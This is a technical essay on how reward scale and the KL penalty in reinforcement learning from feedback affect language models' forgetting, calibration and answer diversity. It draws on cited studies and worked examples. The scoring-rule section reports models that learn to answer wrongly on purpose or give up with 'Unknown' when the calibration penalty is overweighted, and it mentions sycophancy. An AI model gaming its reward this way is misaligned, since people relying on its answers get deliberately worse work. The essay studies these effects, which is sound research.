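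Every output the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. If the rewards for a prompt span a range R, no output's probability can fall by more than a factor of e^(λR). This guarantee is weak at common settings. With a 0/1 reward, β = 0.05 and a reference pass rate of 10%, each failing output becomes about 49 million times less likely.

Properties that the reward ignores can still change if they are correlated with it. Let g be any measurable property of an output, such as its length or whether it cites a source. Its average under the target changes at the rate

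dE[g]/dλ = Cov(g, r)

with the covariance taken under the target. For small λ, the total change is about λ times the covariance under the reference. If 20% of reference outputs cite a source, and these score 0.5 higher on average than the rest, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. At λ = 1, the share of outputs citing a source would rise by roughly 8 percentage points. Anyone with a pool of scored reference outputs can estimate such side effects before training.

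### How drift grows with reward scale

Taking g to be the reward itself shows that expected reward rises at the rate Var(r). The drift, KL(p_λ‖π_ref), equals λ·E[r] − log Z, where E[r] is the expected reward under the target. Since the derivative of log Z is also E[r], those terms cancel, and the drift grows at the rate λ·Var(r). If the variance stays close to its value under the reference, adding up these rates from zero to λ gives

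reward gain ≈ λ·Var(r)

KL(p_λ‖π_ref) ≈ λ²·Var(r)/2

Doubling a small reward therefore doubles the gain but roughly quadruples the drift. In the earlier four-answer example, the variance under the reference is 0.3475.

| λ | Gain, exact | Gain, approximate | KL, exact | KL, approximate | Variance under the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
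| 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 1.74 | 2.65 | 4.34 | 0.06 |

The drift almost exactly quadruples from λ = 1 to λ = 2. At λ = 5, the approximation overstates the drift by 64%, because the target distribution assigns about 94% probability to answer 4, leaving little variance.

Eliminating λ from the two approximations gives

reward gain ≈ √(2·Var(r)·KL)

The square-root pattern explained earlier, which Korbak and colleagues took from 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, holds for small drifts even if rewards aren't normally distributed and the model doesn't follow p_λ. Along any smooth path away from the reference, the reward at first changes in proportion to the step size, and the KL divergence in proportion to the step size squared. A straight line on a plot of reward against √KL is therefore poor evidence that a run is following the targets.

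The slope of that line is more informative. p_λ achieves the highest reward possible for a given drift, so for small drifts the slope cannot exceed √(2·Var(r)). If rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5 within prompts, the limit is about 2.1 per square root of a nat. A run with a slope of 1 uses about 4.5 times as much KL as necessary to reach the same reward.

The approximation is reliable only while λ times the reward's standard deviation is well below 1, which corresponds to a drift well under half a nat. RLHF runs often drift much further. The square-root pattern continues only if the reward's variance under the target stays roughly constant as λ rises, as it does with normally distributed rewards. Any reward with a maximum eventually breaks the pattern, because the variance falls towards zero as the outputs approach that maximum.

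### The ceiling for pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail reward, the exact target's drift from the reference model has an upper limit. Dymetman shows that as λ rises, the drift approaches −log A₁, where A₁ is the reference model's pass rate. This limit equals the KL divergence of the filtered model from the reference. At a pass rate of 10%, it is 2.303 nats.

| λ | β | Pass rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
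|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.298 | 6.70 |
| 20 | 0.05 | Almost exactly 100% | 2.303 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | Almost exactly 100% | 2.303 | 87.7 |

Multiplying the reward by 5 at β = 0.05 moves the target from λ = 20 to λ = 100, but nobody sampling from the target would notice the change. Only the forward KL still grows, because failing outputs become rarer. If a model loses knowledge when an already large reward is scaled up further, the exact target on prompts like this cannot be the reason, although a network that misses the target may still behave differently.

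The ceiling is much higher for a reward model, which usually gives its top score to a single text. The ceiling is then −log of that text's probability under the reference model. For a 500-token text with an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats per token, the ceiling is 250 nats, so rescaling can keep moving the target distribution for far longer.

A larger λ also never lowers the exact target's pass rate on any prompt, so if a training prompt's pass rate ends below the reference model's, training has not reached the target. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tests something close to this on held-out prompts. It tracks each prompt's success rate during GRPO training and measures losses within the training domains that the run never recovers. Replaying earlier successful outputs led to higher final training rewards in all six mathematics and coding settings plotted,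 which suggests that the ordinary runs had stopped short of their optimum.

### Prompts outside training

A prompt that never appears in training adds no reward or penalty term to J, so J is the same whatever distribution the model gives over its outputs. If every prompt had its own parameters, training would leave the model's answers to unseen prompts unchanged. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on mathematics can change its answers about French history, and the penalty does not count that change, whatever the value of β.

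Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, blame this mismatch for the penalty's failure to prevent forgetting. They prove that a model's average score on an old task can change by at most B·√(KL/2), where B is the range of the score and KL is the forward divergence between the old and new models over whole outputs to the old task's prompts. For a score from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, the full range of the score, so the bound is uninformative. GRPO's penalty is computed on the new task's prompts, so keeping it small protects the old task only if the two sets of prompts are similar.

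*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result under a stronger assumption. It models the data as a mixture of old and new behaviour. Supervised training on new examples alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while reverse-KL training towards a target that includes the old behaviour preserves it. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the target includes the old behaviour, since the usual objective defines no target on prompts outside training.

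### How much models forget

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best evidence, in *RL's Razor*, that drift on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. When they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, performance on those benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but caused much more forgetting.

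Forward KL on the new task was the best of the predictors of forgetting tested in a small image classifier trained to convergence. It explained 96% of the variation, compared with 93% for reverse KL and at most 58% for any measure of weight change. In language models, forward KL explained 71%. Supervised training of the classifier on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reduced forgetting does not depend on using a reinforcement learning algorithm.

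The relation between KL and forgetting cannot hold for every change in reward scale. In the table for a 10% pass rate, raising λ from 20 to 100 multiplies the forward KL by more than five but leaves the model's visible behaviour the same. Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for small drifts, which may be why both predicted forgetting well in the classifier.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relation in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. Across models, methods and tasks, forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation. Across the six GRPO runs they tabulate, the correlation is about −0.65. For example, Llama-3.2-1B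 had a KL of 70.6 after training on arithmetic puzzles and improved slightly on the other tasks, but it had a KL of only 2.6 after training on instruction following and lost 1.6 points. Six runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that KL values from different tasks are not comparable.

The two groups agree that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own current outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like supervised training. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in supervised training by generating new examples from the model at the start of each epoch.

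They also compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0, and found similar forgetting except in Llama models trained on instruction following. This is unsurprising given the target formula, because with a 0/1 reward, β = 0.05 gives a λ of at least 20, and the exact target's drift is already near its maximum on most prompts. The comparison shows that a small penalty makes little difference, but it does not test one large enough to keep the target close to the reference.

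Forgetting was much greater in more recent experiments with models that read images. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five tasks in sequence, chosen partly because they were recent and unfamiliar to the model. They suspect that earlier studies used tasks that pretraining had already covered. After training with GRPO, the model's average score on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test rose from 56.9% to 65.1%, but accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

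Training on a single task can do similar damage. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on navigation, medical questions or puzzles, and tested them on ten other benchmarks. In the worst GRPO run, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% accuracy on the medical task but lost 67.4% of its original score on one benchmark. Penalties with β between 0.001 and 0.01 did not reliably prevent such losses. Four text-only models in the same study forgot far less, so the difference in model type may explain much of the disagreement with the 2025 results.

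The effect of adding a penalty varied even in its direction:

| Training | Measure | GRPO without penalty | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B, five tasks in sequence | Final accuracy averaged over the five tasks | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Kumar and colleagues, InternVL3.5-1B, medical questions | Relative change on the worst benchmark | −56.6% | −25.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Gemma 4 E2B, medical questions | Relative change on the worst benchmark | −13.4% | −52.7% |

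The last two rows each compare single runs at one learning rate, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. Luo and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit across model sizes.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by moving the penalty to other inputs. Before training, they ran the reference model on 1,280 sequences of random tokens and stored summaries of its next-token predictions. During training, they penalised the model for predicting differently on those sequences. Across the nine combinations of task and model size, the largest loss on any benchmark was 9.1%, whereas every baseline they ran on all nine lost at least 36% on at least one benchmark. This supports the argument that the usual penalty acts on the wrong prompts. According to their theory, random text can prevent incidental damage, but protecting abilities close to the new task requires relevant examples.

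### New ability or sharpening

Reward training can also improve answers to prompts it never used, which raises the question of whether it teaches new skills or only brings out old ones. The word "sharpening" often covers two separate ideas: tempering the reference distribution, and concentrating probability on correct answers that the reference could already produce, even if rarely.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested the first idea in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They trained models on mathematics, rewarding either correct answers or high log-probability under the reference model. The table gives accuracy at the end of training. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

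| Training | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024: pass@1 | Pass@16 | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500: pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 45.6% | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| Correctness, β = 0.01 | 36.9% | 56.7% | 64.0% | 88.7% |
| Correctness, β = 0.0001 | 45.3% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 88.2% |
| Correctness, no penalty | 40.9% | 66.7% | 66.9% | 87.9% |
| Reference log-probability | 12.0% | 23.3% | 19.6% | 26.3% |

Rewarding log-probability at first improved accuracy, then sharply reduced it. The training reward kept rising, so the problem was the reward rather than the optimiser. Every additional token lowers an output's log-probability, so this reward favours very short answers. When Mittal and colleagues made all training outputs the same length, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% on MATH-500 instead of 19.6%. Training for correctness still did better, which is good evidence that its gains don't come from tempering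 alone.

The second idea is harder to rule out. Suppose the reference solves a training problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@16 is about 0.16%, but at λ = 20 the target solves the problem almost every time. This would look like a new ability, even though the target only reweights outputs that the reference could already produce. The large rise in pass@16 on AIME therefore doesn't show that training created solutions the reference could not produce. On MATH-500, pass@16 hardly moved while pass@1 rose by almost 9 points, as one would expect if training mostly made existing solutions more reliable. Dymetman also cites studies in which the trained model's success over many attempts fell below the original model's. The exact target would not cause this loss of variety on training prompts.

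Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0001 is equivalent to multiplying the reward by 100, but at either value, a model that exactly matched the target distribution would almost always solve any training problem that the reference model has a realistic chance of solving. The 8-point difference on AIME between the two values must therefore come from how far training got, how its effects carried over to new problems, or chance.

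### What to measure

None of these experiments on forgetting and sharpening multiplied the reward while holding β fixed. The experiments that varied β give only indirect evidence, because training runs can differ even when their targets are the same. A direct test would multiply the reward by several constants, using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the reward's standard deviation, and compare forgetting first at equal reward and then at equal drift. The first comparison would show how much the model forgets in reaching a given level of performance, and the second would show whether scale affects forgetting beyond the drift it causes.

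One can estimate the forward KL in Luo and colleagues' bound for a particular model by sampling the reference model's outputs on a broad set of prompts unrelated to training and averaging log π_ref − log π over them. This doesn't require a grader. A large value means the model's behaviour has changed, but only testing its abilities directly can show whether they have become worse.

Benchmark results should include each score as well as the average. Kumar and colleagues suggest a "worst-k curve", which plots the average relative change over the k most damaged benchmarks, from k = 1 up to the full set. The curve needs a baseline at small k, because the worst of several noisy results looks bad even when nothing has changed. If each of ten changes has an independent error of 2%, the worst will average about −3%. Running the reference model through the same tests twice gives an estimate of this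 effect.

A few attempts per problem are not enough to show that a model has gained a new ability, because the reference may need thousands of samples to produce a rare solution. For training prompts with a pass/fail reward, output probabilities provide another test. At the exact target, a correct output can be at most 1/A₁ times as likely as it was under the reference, where A₁ is the reference's pass rate. If the reference passes 10% of the time and a correct solution has become 1,000 times more likely, the model has done more than filter out wrong answers. It may have learned a better method or only memorised one solution, and testing it on new problems of the same kind can help tell which.

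## Judging calibration

After reward training, a language model can answer more questions correctly while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. This matters to anyone who uses that confidence to decide which answers to check. A larger reward scale can damage calibration even when the reward contains no errors.

### Implied and stated confidence

Implied confidence is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its answer, such as "I am 90% sure". The two can differ. For example, a model may answer "Paris" in 99% of samples but write "60% sure" each time.

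For a multiple-choice question, researchers read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the option letters. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different outputs with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of "True", which they called P(True).

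A reliability curve compares any of these measures with accuracy. One sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and overconfidence puts the curve below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and the other half with 60% confidence. If 70% of the first half and 60% of the second half are right, its ECE is 0.10.

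A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ECE values from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers score only the top answer and others score every option.

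### Why the target is overconfident

Suppose a model can't tell a set of two-option questions apart. Answer A is right on 70% of them, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.70, so it is calibrated. Training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The model can't tell the questions apart, so it has to use one distribution for all of them, and only the average rewards matter, which are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If it could tell them apart, the target would favour the right answer on each. The optimum multiplies the reference odds by exp(0.4/β). At β = 1, the odds rise from 2.33 to 3.48, which gives A a probability of 0.78. At β = 0.1, the probability is 0.99. It stays at the reference value of 0.70 only when λ = 0.

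More generally, if the reference gives an answer its true chance p of being right, the target's log-odds are

log(p/(1 − p)) + λ·(2p − 1)

The reference's log-odds already reflect how often the answer is right, and training adds that information again through the reward. At β = 0.1, the share of sampled answers that are right rises from 58% to 69.7%, because the model now rarely picks B. But its ECE, measured on the more likely answer, rises from zero to 0.29.

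A calibrated reward model doesn't prevent this. Suppose annotators know the right answers, but the reward model can't tell the questions apart either. It then learns a reward gap of log(7/3), so the target's odds on A are (7/3)^(1 + 1/β), a probability of 0.84 at β = 1. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a calibrated reward makes the penalised objective a principled Bayesian update. That seems right when the reward adds evidence that the reference lacks, but in this example both reflect the same evidence.

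The tilt can also improve calibration. If the reference gives both answers a probability of 0.5, the pass/fail target at λ = 2 raises A to 0.69, which is almost perfectly calibrated. Reward training therefore improves the calibration of an underconfident reference up to a point, but it makes a calibrated one overconfident.

### What one temperature can repair

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between two answers by T. In the 70% example at β = 0.1, a temperature of about 5.7 restores the original probability. The table shows the effect of the same temperature on other questions, again assuming a calibrated reference.

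| Chance that the answer is right | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 | Target at β = 0.1, sampled at T = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.917 | 0.604 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.9994 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.99996 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.99999 | 0.89 |

With equal numbers of questions in each row, a temperature of T = 5.7 lowers the ECE at β = 0.1 from 0.19 to 0.02. The correction works well for mid-range probabilities because log(p/(1 − p)) is close to 2·(2p − 1) there, so training multiplies the log-odds by a nearly constant factor that a single temperature can divide out. The factor is 6 near even odds but only 4.1 at 95%, so dividing by 5.7 makes the model underconfident on questions it nearly always gets right.

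Tilting and tempering generally differ, but they are equivalent with the calibrated reward model described above, so a temperature of 1 + 1/β restores every row exactly.

This may explain an early result from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that a model Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless was badly miscalibrated. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. In the examples here, that temperature would correspond to a β of about 0.67 with the calibrated reward model or 0.31 with a pass/fail reward. But nobody has established that the tilt caused the miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues call the test a quick experiment, and a run that stopped short of its target could also have sharpened the probabilities.

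They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The formula doesn't predict this for the exact target. At β = 0.01, a temperature of about 48 would still return the 70% case to 70% and bring the 95% case to 87%. If no temperature works, training has probably not reached the target, or the reference was not calibrated.

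The repair is useful for reading confidence from a few answer options, but not for generating text. At T = 5.7, a token with a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 9% as likely as the top answer, so eleven such tokens together are about as likely as that answer.

More flexible corrections exist. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration after RLHF by 10–50% over earlier methods. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model to reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy, and argues that a single temperature can't handle changes in the kind of question. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also changes the model, combining an entropy term that discourages overconfidence with a term that preserves task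 performance.

Raising the temperature does little to reduce the confidence that models express in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that even at the highest temperatures, models were still more likely to use confident phrasing than hedging. It also tested OpenAssistant's reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. At β = 1, that gap would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedged one by about 360. Doubling the reward would raise the factor to about 130,000.

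### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration widely known. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence in each option closely matched how often that option was correct, but post-training made the match significantly worse. The report didn't separate the effect of reward training from that of the rest of post-training.

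Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration more broadly, running more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

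In a comparison of three models, Mistral-7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation, which has the same target as RLHF with a KL penalty. This is the most direct evidence that preference training itself contributes to poorer calibration, although it comes from one model family and one setting of β.

Their explanation fits the tilt formula, because reward training applies the kind of tilt that pretraining would have removed. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average −log probability that the model gives the correct text. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no tilt that depends only on its confidence would lower this loss. In the 70% example, the loss is 0.61 nats for the reference, 0.63 for the target at β = 1 and 1.46 at β = 0.1.

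*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures both kinds of confidence on MMLU. The table gives ECE over all four options. "Tuned" means the released instruction-tuned model. The chat template is the text that marks which words are the user's and which are the model's.

| Model | Implied: base | Implied: tuned, no template | Implied: tuned, template | Stated percentage: base | Stated percentage: tuned, template |
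|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Tuning raised the ECE of implied confidence by 0.13 on average, and the template added another 0.03. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even in the base models. The researchers asked about every option, and three out of four were wrong, so a model that endorses every option does very badly on this test. Tuning includes everything developers did between the two releases, so the differences can't be attributed to reward scale.

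Studies of pass/fail training isolate the reward step better. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident about every problem. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the lack of an entropy bonus, and say that without one the optimum must put all probability on one output. Dymetman's five-output example contradicts that claim about the optimum, so the collapse depends on how training proceeds.

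In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The model trained with a pass/fail reward reached 63.0% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE by stating 100% confidence every time.

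Pass/fail training lowered the ECE from the base model's 0.53 on this test, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7%. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The training prompts didn't ask for a confidence, so the target formula doesn't predict the confidence levels the model stated when asked later.

Few experiments vary β and measure anything close to calibration. *Where to Look* (2026) did so for an agent that explores a scene and stops when it judges it has reached a given viewpoint. Wrong stops rose from 2.4% before GRPO training to 10.9% at β = 0.05 and 23.5% at β = 0.01. The direction matches the theory, but overall success also fell, from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%. A larger λ can't lower the exact target's success rate on training tasks, so poor optimisation or poor transfer to new tasks probably explains much of the change.

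### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of repairing confidence afterwards, developers can include it in the reward. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p of being right. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used as a reward, its expected value is

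−p·(1 − q)² − (1 − p)·q² = −(q − p)² − p·(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the best choice is q = p. Damani and colleagues add this score to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected total simplifies to p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be correct and sets q to that answer's true probability of being correct.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, less than a point below the pass/fail model's. On the six other datasets its ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's. The prompt asked the model to analyse its uncertainty, but this doesn't account for all of the improvement. With that prompt, the pass/fail model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, while the model trained on the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

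Without a KL penalty, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves this optimum unchanged, but multiplying only the Brier part can change it. If that part has weight k, a calibrated model that answers correctly with probability p has an expected reward of p − k·p·(1 − p). At k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, so the best policy on these harder questions is to answer wrongly on purpose.

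Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the Brier weight must not exceed 1 when a right answer earns 1. They tested the consequences on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing sources: easy | HotpotQA with missing sources: hard | DeepMath: hard | BigMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
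| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.04% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

Some of the trained models gave up, answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The log score (log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one) is also proper, but its penalty has no limit. At weight 1, giving up is the best policy whenever p is below about 0.65. The theory shows which rewards make giving up the best policy, but it doesn't predict whether training will find it. On BigMath's hard problems, a weight of 2 did almost no damage.

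Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration also conflict during training, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence tends to push against correct answers too. They apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B matched GRPO's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128. It was 4.3% more accurate than with Damani and colleagues' method, which had lowered accuracy only slightly in its original tests.

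*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct answers for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. It avoids stated confidence numbers because they vary between answers with the same meaning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from single answers to distributions over several answers.

### Scoring rules under a KL penalty

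With a KL penalty, the scale of a scoring rule matters again. For a given answer, the target over stated confidence is

p_λ(q) ∝ π_ref(q)·exp(−λ·(q − p)²)

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the reference model states 95% nine times out of ten and 70% otherwise. The squared error of stating 95% is 0.0625, so the target distribution multiplies the odds of stating the honest 70% by exp(0.0625/β).

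| β | Probability of stating 70% | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.10 | 92.5% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 92.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 90.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 70.4% |

At β = 0.1, a correctness reward raises the implied confidence in the earlier example from 0.70 to 0.99, but the Brier reward barely changes the confidence the model states. A team that keeps a KL penalty may therefore need a much smaller β for the confidence than for the answer. Ma and colleagues separate the two groups of tokens, so one way to do this is to give the confidence tokens their own β.

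Under the log score, λ acts as a number of observed questions. The target multiplies the reference probability of each q by q^(λp)·(1 − q)^(λ(1 − p)), which is the likelihood of seeing λp right answers and λ(1 − p) wrong ones. So β = 0.05 counts as evidence from 20 questions, and β = 0.001 as evidence from 1,000.

Rescaling the reward can stop a proper scoring rule from producing calibrated predictions. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using the log score and β = 0.001. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. Removing its division by the group's standard deviation lowered the ECE to 0.04, and PPO did equally well. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO moved every prediction to 0.99 or 0.01, depending on whether the true probability was above or below one half.

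The reason is easiest to see when the predictions in a group are close together. All are scored against the same outcome, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps only each prediction's relative position in the group. A prediction one standard deviation above the group's average prediction gets an advantage of +1 if the outcome is yes and −1 if it is no. When the true probability is 70%, its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, however high the group's average is, so predictions keep rising until they reach the limit. The same calculation holds for the Brier score. Anyone training with a scoring rule should therefore turn off this normalisation, as Tan and colleagues did.

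### Other causes of overconfidence

Reward scale explains only part of the miscalibration in released models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, either as the model's own message or as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's reduced miscalibration without retraining.

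Reasoning before answering can also make a model poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation applies only when a model can predict its distribution of answers before it starts writing, which it rarely can on a hard mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

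*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs, and benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Scaling up the reward makes the second problem worse when training uses the same scoring. Suppose a reference model declines to answer half the time and is right on 10% of its attempts. The target multiplies the odds of attempting an answer by exp(0.1/β), so the model declines 12% of the time at β = 0.05 and almost never at β = 0.01. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that turning abstentions into confident answers can also inflate apparent gains in ability, and recommends reporting abstention rates alongside accuracy.

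The earlier plot of log-ratio against reward can also show how much of a model's overconfidence is consistent with the tilt. If the reference is calibrated and the reward is pass/fail, each option's average reward equals its reference probability. For questions like those in training, that probability can therefore replace the reward in the plot. Both models need the same prompt without a chat template, because the template's effect would also appear in the plot.

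## Judging the diversity of answers

Sampling a model several times is useful only if the samples differ. A writer may want ten different opening lines, and a program searching for a proof benefits from making different attempts. Reward training often reduces this variety. The target formula gives the odds between any two answers, so it can show how much of this reduction comes from the scale of the reward.

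### The odds between two answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* puts the comparison in logarithms:

log(p_λ(y₁)/p_λ(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference gives two outputs the same probability, only the reward gap matters. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. The target then makes the better output e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. So if a reward model scores two good poems 7.9 and 8.0, the target in effect produces only the second. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

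If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the outputs keep their reference odds for any β and multiplier. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure when the odds are very uneven, because they call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. But the imbalance comes from the reference model, not from reward training.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, a single value of β makes the two outputs equally likely:

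β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

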